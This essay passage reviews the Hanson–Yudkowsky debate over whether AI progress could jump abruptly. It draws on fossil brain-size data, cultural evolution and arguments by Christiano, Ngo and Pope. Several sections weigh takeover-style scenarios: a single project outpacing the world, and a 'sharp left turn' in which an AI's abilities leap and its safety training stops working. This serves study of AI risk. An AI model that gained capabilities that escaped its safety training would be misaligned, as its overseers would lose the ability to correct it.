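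In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry did. Hanson wrote afterwards that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the design of minds are. If there are a few enormous ones, the first team to find one could get far ahead of everyone else. He expected mostly small ones, because research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements.

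In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson asked how one project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. If better software helps to write better software, it helps people outside the project too. A project that hides its discoveries also gives up the money it could have earned by selling them. He compared the idea to hearing in the year 1000 that "industry" is coming and imagining that a blacksmith will forge it alone. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a later version of the argument, in which the local scenario starts with a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale. Hanson's objection is strongest against that scenario, because a project that already held a large share of the world's computers would need a much smaller advantage to outpace everyone else.

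Yudkowsky thought that even a modest project could compete with the whole world. Counting every synapse of seven billion people gives roughly 10^26 operations per second. But most people aren't scientists, and most scientists don't work on AI. They also sleep, spend years at school and explain things to one another in words. After these deductions, he suspected that the thinking directed at the relevant problems would amount to no more computation than a moderately well-funded project could buy. He put no number on any of the deductions, so this remains a guess.

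Hanson usually responded by asking why AIs would escape the same overheads, since they too might have to spend most of their effort earning enough to keep running. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could do routine paid work with a small part of its computing power. But if many AIs competed for such work, the pay would fall. Yudkowsky replied that an AI far ahead of its rivals would face less competition, which assumes the local explosion he was trying to support.

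### AlphaGo Zero and the gap between leaders and followers

The argument resumed in October 2017, when Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. It learned without human games, reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, and used one neural network where earlier versions had used two. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side because the program discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. A single laboratory had also built it without needing components from a wide market of suppliers. And in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any AI redesigning itself. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all the practice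 it needs.

Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple tools with superhuman abilities at particular tasks, such as sorting a list. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition to these tools but doubted that it was anywhere near the last one needed. He argued that work across a whole economy takes complicated combinations of tools, whose details matter more than their overall design. In his view, the best evidence about broad abilities would come from systems that have them, and his main example, the human brain, looked complicated.

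Language models have since supported parts of both views. One fairly simple design now handles a very wide range of tasks, which fits poorly with Hanson's expectation of many separately built parts. But the models learned from a vast amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero did without human knowledge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. A commenter on the review agrees with Hanson about human knowledge but with Yudkowsky on another point, because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and reuse little from earlier ones. The commenter also thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the questions.

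So far, followers in AI have stayed within months of the leaders. The available measurements compare the best proprietary models with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

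This looks more like Hanson's world than Yudkowsky's, but it may not last. In 2008 Hanson wrote that information leaks help keep competitors close together, while legal barriers can widen the gaps between them. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

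The value of a lead also depends on the speed of progress. If the ability of AI systems, by whatever measure, doubled every year, a 93-day lead would make the leader's system about 19% more capable than its followers' systems. If it doubled every week, the same lead would make the leader's system about 10,000 times as capable, unless the followers could copy the leader's discoveries as fast as it made them.

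## Does the pace of hominid evolution show undiminished returns to better brains?

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns on cognitive reinvestment are large comes from the hominids, the human lineage after it split from that of chimpanzees. He used three markers in the fossil record: *Australopithecus*, which walked upright but had a brain about the size of an ape's; the later, larger-brained *Homo erectus*; and *Homo sapiens*. He put 3.2 million years between the first two and 1.8 million between the last two.

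His argument starts from the premise that the process of evolution changed little over this time. Hominid brains improved through random mutation, the reshuffling of genes by sex, and the survival of whatever worked slightly better. Nothing as fundamental as the origin of sex altered that process during the history of mammals. If the second step had been ten times as hard as the first, it should have taken about 32 million years. It took 1.8 million, so improving minds apparently did not get steeply harder, at least up to the human level. Evolution also worked on brains from the outside, whereas a mind that works on itself applies more skill after every gain, so it should improve faster and faster even if the difficulty rises in the same way.

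Yudkowsky expected a "bottleneck or breakthrough": a self-improving mind would either stall at a low level, where its improvements are trivial compared with those made by millions of years of natural selection, or get past that level and accelerate. Slow, steady self-improvement would be possible only in a range between these outcomes, which he thought could be narrow.

### Measuring progress between fossils

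The two intervals mean little unless we know how much thinking improved in each. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself and admitted that he was "waving" his hands in reply. He pointed to throats shaped for speech, preserved tools and campfires, which to him "just sort of look linear" or slightly better. He also cited a graph of brain size with a similar shape.

The choice of fossils does not matter much. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines 14 earlier studies into a brain-size series that begins 3.2 million years ago. Starting there shortens the first interval to 1.4 million years. The second interval is then about 1.3 times as long as the first, compared with 0.56 times using Yudkowsky's dates, and both ratios are far below ten.

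The choice of scale matters more. A line fitted through Gingerich's 233 skulls rises by about 52% per million years, from roughly 405 cubic centimetres three million years ago to 615, then 930, and finally 1,410 at present. The gains accelerate when measured in cubic centimetres (210, 315 and 480) but are steady in percentage terms. This is Chalmers's worry about measures of intelligence again, and we can't tell from fossils which scale is closer to the ability to think.

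The smooth line also obscures long pauses in growth. Gingerich found that brain size barely changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stopped growing until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. On this reading, nearly all the growth happened in 1.2 million of the 3.2 million years, so elapsed time is a poor measure of difficulty.

Gingerich also estimated the typical change from one generation to the next, in either direction, at 0.15 standard deviations, almost exactly what biologists measure in living populations. The whole series spans about 13 standard deviations, which brains could have covered in under 90 generations, or a little over 2,000 years, if every change had gone the same way. No population could keep this up, since selection would run short of genetic variation. Still, the contrast with the actual pace suggests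 that bigger brains were usually not hard to produce, and that for long periods either their drawbacks were too great or their benefits were too small.

In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skull capacities, repeating the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible dates, body weights and family trees. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. This supports the claim that progress didn't slow down but counts against the claim that selection pressure was constant. The researchers take the different rates as a sign that selection for larger brains was stronger in some species and periods than in others.

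A bigger problem for the whole inference is that steady selection may not have driven the change in the first place. In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (July 2026), Hubbe and Harvati sorted 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls into eight groups and compared six models of how skulls change over time. For the main trend in braincase shape leading to *Homo sapiens*, a random walk received 96% of the statistical support and steady directional selection less than 4%. For braincase size, the best model was stasis. If nothing was steadily optimizing hominid brains, we can't calculate a return, because there was no optimization effort to compare with the gains.

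That claim goes further than the data support. The test penalizes complicated models, and a lineage with only a handful of steps provides little data to justify an extra parameter. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge this, and add that they measured the outside of the skull, not the brain. *Accelerated evolution increased craniofacial divergence between humans and great apes* compares humans with other apes and finds about twice as much change in the human skull as neutral evolution predicts, a sign of selection. So selection probably did favor something about the human head, but the claim that the pressure was steady over three million years is hard to defend.

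All of this evidence concerns the skull. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a survey of explanations of human evolution, lists brain volume, technology and foraging range as traits that researchers can plot over time in useful detail. Cooperation has no accepted measure, and the list doesn't include thinking ability.

### Did bigger brains pay for themselves?

Yudkowsky argued from how evolution allocates energy, rather than inferring from larger brains that a given number of extra neurons yields a given amount of intelligence. An animal can use energy for its brain, its immune system or anything else, and over many generations selection should adjust the allocation until one more unit of energy brings the same reproductive benefit wherever it goes. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If more thinking would bring little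 advantage, the species should evolve a smaller brain, just as a household that already has enough light spends less on electricity after switching to efficient bulbs. If more thinking is still valuable, the brain should grow.

Hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concluded that better neural algorithms had made larger brains more worthwhile, an example of what economists call the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use. He also concluded that the benefits of additional thinking had not fallen off sharply.

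This assumes that the algorithms did improve a lot. Yudkowsky thought so because selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, human intelligence would have taken much less time to evolve. Biologists who count neurons have found less sign of redesign than one might expect. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass, cortical volume and division of neurons between regions expected of a primate with that many neurons. Only the total number of neurons is remarkable, and the paper suggests that our ancestors reached it by overcoming an energy limit that holds other apes back. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the extra size mainly to a few regulators of gene activity, which extended rapid fetal brain growth into early infancy.

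If that is the main explanation, brains grew because food became richer or easier to get, and their growth is not evidence of better algorithms. The growth would still suggest that extra neurons were worth the energy they used. But we can learn little from neuron counts about how neurons are wired, so the counts can't rule out the improvements that Yudkowsky had in mind.

The neuron counts are also imprecise. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the usual figure of 86 billion neurons to four male brains. Another laboratory used the same method on five female brains and got an average of 67 billion. With so few brains, the first average could lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion and the second from 61 to 73 billion. Among the five female brains, the heavier ones did not clearly have more neurons.

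More neurons don't reliably mean more ability either. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found in *The elephant brain in numbers* that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps because of specialized senses and movements. Brain size relative to body size is no better a guide to ability. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that this measure gives the wrong result when capuchin monkeys are compared with gorillas.

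Breeding experiments offer cleaner evidence. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, counted neurons in guppies from lines bred for larger or smaller brains, which differed by more than 15% in relative brain mass. The larger-brained guppies had correspondingly more neurons, and earlier tests had found differences in cognition between the lines. However, a study of mice did not find such a link, and *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calls even the evidence from primates ambiguous. Yudkowsky was also cautious, noting that brain size and IQ correlate at only about 0.3 among people and that von Neumann did not seem to need a brain twice the normal size.

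A mathematical model challenges the Jevons argument in a different way, because brains expand in it without direct selection for brain size. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) simulates how a female divides her energy between brain, body and reproductive tissue as she grows up. The model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of seven hominid species. Selection acts on the number of ovarian follicles, which determines fertility, and the brain expands because its size is genetically correlated with follicle number late in development. If human brains evolved this way, their growth does not show that each extra gram of brain raised fertility by itself.

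Yet the model also partly supports Yudkowsky. It produces human-sized brains only if people face hard problems in getting food and the returns to learning diminish weakly, and brains stay smaller when the returns diminish strongly. González-Forero suspects that weakly diminishing returns come from accumulated culture, which would make them a product of the population more than of the individual brain. The model is greatly simplified and leaves out males and sexual reproduction. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* tested it against fossils and found a fairly good match for the growth in brain size, followed by a slight decrease about 180,000 years ago.

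Real brains did shrink, but later and by more. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the loss at about 10%, or 100 to 150 millilitres, over the last 10,000 years, and *Shrunken Social Brains?* notes that smaller bodies don't fully explain it. This is a problem for the Jevons argument by its own logic. If growing brains show that more thinking still brought returns, shrinking ones suggest that it had stopped doing so, in the same years in which people invented farming, writing and cities. Yudkowsky allowed in a footnote that returns could have levelled off recently without people becoming any less intelligent. But then reproductive returns can differ from intellectual returns. Von Neumann, for example, had one child, as Yudkowsky pointed out. The evidence used in the Jevons argument is only about reproductive returns.

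### Stronger selection and the arithmetic of mutations

If natural selection for better brains was much stronger after *Homo erectus* than before, the short second interval could contain an enormous amount of optimization. Brains could then have become much harder to improve, even though the improvements took little time. Yudkowsky thought some increase in selection pressure was almost certain, because the more hominids did with their brains, the more their competition would have depended on brain quality.

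In the growth law, the value of r depends heavily on the size of this increase. Brain volume can stand in for the technology and selection on brains for the research labor. Volume grew at a steady percentage rate while multiplying by 3.8, so r is above one only if selection grew by less than a factor of 3.8. If selection grew tenfold, r would be about 0.6. Volume is a crude stand-in for ability, but the example shows that "not ten times as long" is far from enough to establish a runaway.

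Yudkowsky answered with population genetics. If carriers of a mutation leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as everyone else, the mutation has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population (fixation). If it does, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. His 2007 blog post *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the example of a mutation with a large advantage, 3%, in a population of 100,000. It has a 94% chance of disappearing, and if it does spread, fixation takes about 768 generations, or 19,000 years at 25 years per generation.

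| Advantage (s) | Population (N) | Chance of fixation | Generations | Years | Successive fixations in 1.8 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100,000 | 6% | 768 | 19,000 | 94 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 2% | 2,763 | 69,000 | 26 |
| 0.3% | 100,000 | 0.6% | 7,675 | 192,000 | 9 |

The last column matters because complicated organs need mutations in sequence. If mutation B helps only animals that already have A, selection barely favors B until A is common. If B brings a 5% advantage alongside A, but only 1% of the population has A, then B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is one in a thousand. Many independent improvements can spread at once, but dependent ones must spread one after another. Yudkowsky used this to explain how human brains could still look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains even if selection on them had become far more intense.

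He also used the same formulas to set a lower limit on returns. A mutation with a tenth of the advantage is a tenth as likely to spread and takes ten times as long. If each improvement to the brain had brought much less benefit than the one before, brain evolution would have almost stopped, however much selection there was. Hawks and colleagues had claimed in 2007, based on DNA, that human genetic change had sped up a hundredfold since the start of farming. The claim shocked him, but he argued that even this left no room for strongly diminishing returns per mutation. Such a speedup would mean that much more optimization separates us from chimpanzees than the dates suggest, and so perhaps a much larger gap in intelligence. He added that many of the recent changes may concern milk, wheat and skin color. There has also been little time for them, since 10,000 years is only 400 generations, about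 half of what the 3% mutation needs to spread.

This reply is weak because s measures offspring, not intelligence. Successive mutations could each add less thinking ability than the last and still have the same s, provided that each bit of ability became more valuable for survival or mating. Yudkowsky recognized this in the case of runaway sexual selection, where being slightly cleverer than one's rivals brings a disproportionate reproductive advantage, and he accepted that such an advantage would be irrelevant to an AI working on protein folding. But better tools, group hunting and language could also have made a slightly better brain more valuable. Two of Yudkowsky's supporting arguments also conflict. According to the Jevons argument, the reproductive returns to larger brains rose, and the more of that rise came from thinking becoming more valuable, the more room there is for cognitive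 returns to have diminished.

The formulas also describe single new mutations. Brain size depends on many genes that already vary within a population, so selection can shift it by making existing variants more or less common, without new mutations. The limit is therefore tighter for new neural circuits than for bigger brains.

### The missing rivals

Yudkowsky argued that if returns had diminished strongly, other species should have nearly caught up with hominids. Full syntax would have been much harder to evolve than protolanguage, which has words but no grammar, so chimpanzees should have reached protolanguage during the long time hominids took to evolve syntax. He contrasted intelligence with poison, which millions of species have without any of them getting far enough ahead of the rest to take over the niche.

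Our species had rivals until quite recently. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out about 40,000 years ago. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes two relatives with much smaller brains. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres. *Homo naledi*, in southern Africa, had a brain of between 465 and 610 cubic centimetres and lived at the same time as the Neanderthals and possibly the first *Homo sapiens*. These species shared most of our evolutionary history, so they aren't examples of a distant lineage catching up. But a leading species that displaces or absorbs the others will end up alone whether or not returns diminish.

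Chimpanzees could also have stayed behind because catching up requires similar selection pressure as well as time, and a forest ape may have had little use for protolanguage. Also, the first species able to wonder why it has no equals will always be ahead of the others. The wide gap between people and every other living animal is still some evidence against sharply diminishing returns, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison with poison suggests.

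### From natural selection to engineering

Even a perfect record of evolution's progress would not show how hard engineers will find the same steps. Yudkowsky argued that each step should be easier for engineers than for evolution, because engineers can plan ahead. Evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, one of them inside a molecule that supplies cells with energy. The intermediate forms are hard to reach by small useful changes, whereas people can imagine the whole wheel and build it.

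Even if improving brains became easier throughout hominid evolution, it need not have become easier by the same amount at every stage. Yudkowsky considered a future in which engineers need 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. This is consistent with the fossil record, but he would still have been "astonished", because people and chimpanzees have most of their neural architecture in common. He reasoned that engineers who could build this shared architecture should not get stuck on the relatively small addition that makes a human. He also gave a low prior probability to any specific kink in the curve without observational support.

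AI development has not followed that order. Developers got language models to write essays and computer programs without first building anything like a chimpanzee, by training them on text that people had written. Yudkowsky had noticed the same thing in chess programs, which beat people by methods that carry over to little else. So the order in which abilities evolved is a doubtful guide to which improvements engineers will find hard.

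Luck could also distort the record. On planets where intelligence never evolved, nobody is there to notice, so its appearance on Earth doesn't show that it was easy. Yudkowsky borrowed an analysis of this problem from Hanson and from Shulman and Bostrom, and explained it with an example about picking locks. Suppose people pick two locks, one after the other. The first takes anywhere from 0 to 200 hours and the second from 0 to 20, with all times in each range equally likely. Only one person in 2,000 opens both within two hours. Those who do spend an average of 40 minutes on each lock, although one is ten times as hard as the other. Similarly, if intelligence required several very improbable steps, those steps should be spread about evenly over the history of planets that have observers, however hard each step was.

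Extremely improbable steps, if evenly spaced, would fall hundreds of millions of years apart on Earth. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* are too short for such a step, and the roughly 50 million from mouse-like ancestors to people probably are too. One could lie further back, for instance at the origin of multicellular life or between spiders and lizards, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would stop engineers for good. This reasoning handles extremely improbable steps well, but it does little to rule out a gradual rise in difficulty among the steps that weren't improbable.

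Hominid evolution also can't show what happens beyond the human level. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply at that point. The size of the birth canal may help explain why human heads stopped growing, but it doesn't limit computers. He also thought psychology had shown that the human mind is far from an optimal design, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He conceded that no single study establishes this and that it was an impression from long acquaintance with the field. The impression seems reasonable, but even if minds could be improved a great deal, improving them could still be very difficult.

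## Was the human advantage a one-time gain from language and culture?

People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't. Human brains are about four times as large, but there are also far more people than chimpanzees, and people can tell one another what they have learned. The more of the gap in achievement these last two differences explain, the smaller the return that can be credited to better brains. Yudkowsky compared this to an investment portfolio with a known total return, where a higher estimate for the stocks means a lower estimate for the bonds.

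This objection is hard to answer with fossils, because it is compatible with nearly everything he inferred from them. Brains may have improved steadily until our ancestors could accumulate knowledge, and most of what followed may have come from that accumulation. The human advantage would then be a one-time gain from crossing a threshold, and we would have no reason to expect a machine with a better brain than ours to outdo us as we outdo chimpanzees.

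### How far past the threshold are people?

Yudkowsky argued both sides in turn. His first reply was that brains and culture depend on each other. Even if brain-computer interfaces could copy skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, chimpanzees probably still wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years. That seems right, but needing both doesn't mean that more of both will keep producing gains.

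He then suggested that people may be only 1% of the way past the communication threshold, not 99%. Unlike people, AIs could copy a whole skill exactly, or work as thousands of Einsteins who can read one another's thoughts.

The objector can grant this and reply that the first 1% of sharing was worth more than the rest. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred million people whose success depends on the most thinking that any one of them can combine. In a simple version, a person who learns nothing from others has only their own thinking to work with, a person who can draw on 1% of everyone else's has about a million people's worth, and a person who can draw on 99% has about 99 million people's worth. The first step multiplies the total by about a million and the second by only 99. On these assumptions, a thousand people who share 1% of their thinking (giving each about 11 people's worth) would do better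 than a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything would do worse than a hundred million who share 1%.

Even here, the remaining gain is 99-fold, which is not small. The result also assumes that what people share simply adds up. Yudkowsky objected that a uranium pile with impurities doesn't behave like this, since small losses matter a great deal in a chain reaction. Suppose a skill passes from person to person and each copy succeeds with probability p. The skill then reaches 1/(1 − p) people on average, counting its inventor. Raising p from 0% to 1% increases the average from 1 to 1.01, raising it to 99% increases the average to 100, and raising it to 99.9% increases the average to 1,000. In this model the last improvements add the most, so how knowledge accumulates matters as much as how far past the threshold people are.

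He also argued that if speech had been the decisive threshold, the printing press and the industrial revolution should not have brought returns that seem well above those of speech or writing. This is decent evidence that gains from sharing knowledge can recur, although so much else changed in those centuries that nobody can credit the press with all the gains. But the example is poor evidence about the effects of better brains, because the press did not change brains.

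### Is human thinking already general?

A different threshold might lie in what a mind can think about. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), a fictional "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so the novel's future has fast computers but no superintelligence. Similarly, a machine that can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer able to run any program, can simulate any other computer if it has enough time and memory.

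Yudkowsky found this argument much less convincing than the one from communication. Someone who can't understand linear algebra could, if immortal and never bored, simulate John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. The tape would then contain an understanding of linear algebra that the person still lacked. An immortal mouse could do the same, so this ability shows little about what a mind can do in a reasonable time.

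He also thought a mind could be more general than ours. It might rewrite its own code to give itself suitable concepts for each new problem. He thought that if there is a true threshold of generality, we are below it. The best argument for the opposite view is that human-level abstraction may be enough to understand every technology that physics allows. People do seem able to understand every future technology they have imagined, but they could hardly have imagined one that was beyond their understanding.

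Yudkowsky closed by replying that all gains are one-time in a sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet inventions keep coming. He was willing to believe that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but less willing to believe that such a young species is already 99% past them, and he was "extremely skeptical" that none lie ahead.

This is a good answer to the claim that no large gains remain, but it doesn't restore his original evidence. The gap between people and chimpanzees was supposed to show that modest changes to a brain bring large returns, and shared knowledge accounts for some unknown part of that gap. He conceded that raw growth records can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain. Further thresholds may well exist, but the case for them depends more on what minds could be like than on what happened to hominids.

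### What people owe to other people

Anthropologists have since developed the objection further. Many animals have culture in the sense that they learn habits from one another. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes cumulative culture, in which each innovation builds on earlier ones until a group can do things no member could have invented alone. Researchers call this the ratchet effect.

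In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people did not succeed through raw intelligence. *Book Review*, an essay on Henrich's book, highlights his stories of European explorers who were stranded in unfamiliar places and usually starved with food all around them. Clever adults could not work out in time what local people had learned over generations. The stories show that ordinary human intelligence is a poor substitute for inherited knowledge, but not how a far more capable mind would have managed.

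Experiments with apes and children support the same conclusion. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but far better on social problems, such as copying a demonstrated solution. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues used a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage, after some 30 hours with the box. Many three- and four-year-olds reached it within two and a half hours, and they taught and copied one another.

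A toddler's brain is far from fully developed, so the first experiment doesn't show that, without culture, human adults would be no cleverer than chimpanzees. The ability to learn from others is also itself a property of brains. If a fairly small change made our ancestors much better learners, then one improvement to the brain brought an enormous return, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted to establish. The remaining dispute is whether there are more improvements like it.

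### Christiano: evolution was selecting for something else

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered an explanation that allows for such a change but denies that AI will see a similar jump. Richard Ngo's essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes the passage at length. Christiano wrote that chimpanzee evolution is "not primarily selecting for making and using technology", doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but selection would have done little to favor them. Evolution doesn't select traits for their benefit to distant descendants, and passing on knowledge helps a group far more than it helps the individual who does it.

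AI developers, by contrast, care about usefulness all along. They should pick up each simple improvement as it becomes available, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. His claim is about how abruptly the returns arrive, not how large they are. As Ngo notes, even Christiano's smooth scenario is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

Ngo gave three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced culture, with a rough probability that each is the most important. Culture may be of little use to a species whose other abilities are not nearly human (40%), selection may not have favored it directly (45%), or it may be too complex for such species to acquire (15%). Only the second fits Christiano's argument well. The first could produce a jump even under direct selection, because the value of copying rises steeply with its accuracy. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% doubles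 the expected length of a chain of learners. A commenter on Ngo's post objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the jumps for different skills need not happen at the same time.

Ngo also doubted that people would continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs, giving this only a 30% chance. AI researchers, for example, dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. If computing power keeps growing while everyone misses an idea, its eventual discovery could cause a larger jump.

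The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied to Ngo that Christiano's argument does not need clever developers. He gave the example of a physics student who later takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. The student's progress in algebra looks sudden, but only because the student had been aiming at physics. Shah thought even developers as blind as evolution would make smooth progress if they kept choosing whichever AI was more useful. Ngo then proposed a thought experiment about breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization. Shah expected much smoother progress than in our own history, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

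Shah has the stronger argument about what evolution was selecting for. But his point defends the forecast only if useful abilities can be improved in small steps. The monkey experiment would test that, though nobody will run it.

### Pope: the learning used to die with the learner

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributed the jump in human abilities to how learning passes between generations. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's general abilities, after which its safety training no longer works. People who expect one often cite human evolution. Pope starts from the fact that nearly everything an animal learns in its life is lost when it dies. Its genes pass to the next generation, but genes change slowly.

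Pope estimated that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. If culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. He counted a brain's update and an evolutionary one as equally informative, which is crude, though he thought this probably understated the brain's advantage. On his account, brains had been learning quickly all along, and the change was that people found a way to keep some of the results, not that brains suddenly got better.

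AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep what it produces, so they don't waste learning on this scale. They do train new models from scratch, but each leading model uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old work would save relatively little. So Pope saw no untapped supply of learning a billion times larger than what developers already use.

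One critic objected that animals have many ways to pass on what they learn, including teaching and imitation, and that Pope had not explained why only humans made such rapid progress. Pope answered that those channels already carry as much as they can, so they give each generation a fixed head start. Human culture carries more and more, so knowledge keeps growing. He added that he had not set out to explain why humans crossed this threshold. That is a fair limit for an essay, but it leaves open what caused the threshold, and therefore whether AI might meet a similar one.

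Pope allowed for two routes to rapid progress: AIs that contribute to AI research, and AIs that seek out their own training data. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that these closely resemble people working out how to teach other people, the mechanism Pope credits for the human jump. Mowshowitz also rejected the claim that evolution provides no evidence. He argued that people would expect slower progress from AI if civilization had taken millions of years of gradual gains, so the jump must be some evidence for faster progress.

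Pope argued that if the human jump was nearly certain to happen whether or not minds have a general tendency to jump, then it is no evidence for that tendency. The logic is sound, but it requires near-certainty about the mechanism. If the jump had only a 50% chance without the general tendency and was certain with it, observing the jump would double the odds that the tendency exists. That would be modest evidence, which seems about right given how much we don't know about the origin of culture.

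Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought Pope had described only one of three ingredients. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he argues that open-ended progress requires generating and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. For example, mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. Language models pass on many ideas, but Byrnes argued in 2025 that they could not yet discard their mistakes and permanently build on what survived. He also noted that AI systems had not proved long-standing conjectures. They have since done so, but this doesn't show that they can keep what they discover without people to sort it and train it into the next model. If they can't, a threshold like the human one could still lie ahead of them.

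### What the tools and fossils can settle

If the human advantage was a one-time gain from culture, tools should have improved slowly at first, then faster once knowledge began to accumulate. After that, the pace should have depended on how many people shared ideas and how well they shared them, and little on further changes to the brain. If better brains bring repeatable gains, tools should have improved along with brains both before and after knowledge began to accumulate.

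The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the first hand-axes to about 1.75 million years ago, systematic bone tools to 1.5 million, definite use of fire to 780,000, and wooden spears to at least 400,000. New kinds of tool accumulate faster later in this list, which is consistent with both views. Older wood and bone are also less likely to survive, which exaggerates the acceleration.

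Hominids made stone tools long before the earliest evidence of cumulative culture, so the human advantage did not begin with toolmaking itself. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in time between early African sites long enough to suggest that hominids ever forgot how to make tools, so they may have passed the knowledge on for a very long time without adding much. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. Tools from that period include stone points fixed to shafts, which modern volunteers find extremely hard to learn to make just by watching.

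That range overlaps with the last long spell of brain growth, which began about 700,000 years ago in Gingerich's series. Better brains could have made cumulative culture possible, or culture could have made larger brains worth the extra food they need. Key describes the same problem with hands. A bone projection that steadies the palm against heavy loads appears in a fossil from 1.42 million years ago, after the first hand-axes. Hominids may have needed it to make hand-axes, in which case older examples are missing from the fossil record, or it may have evolved because they used them. Key calls this "circular causality" and expects it to be hard to resolve.

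The last 10,000 years are the only period in which culture clearly advanced without brain growth. Major inventions kept coming although brains shrank. This favors the cultural explanation of recent progress and counts against the idea that culture's benefits arrived all at once. But no population in that period had both substantially better brains than the others and the same access to shared knowledge, so the period provides no way to measure what better brains would have added.

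## What do chess programs show about returns to computing power and to better algorithms?

Unlike fossils, chess programs let us measure the gains from more computing power separately from the gains from better algorithms, at least for one game. We can run the same program on computers of different speeds, or different programs on the same computer, and count the wins.

### Elo ratings and the cost of looking ahead

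Players and programmers measure chess strength with the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human players. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and the difference between two ratings predicts the average score. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 rating points, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 1/1.56, which is about 64 points from a hundred games. If A leads by 400 rating points, the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91 points from a hundred games, for odds of 10 to 1.

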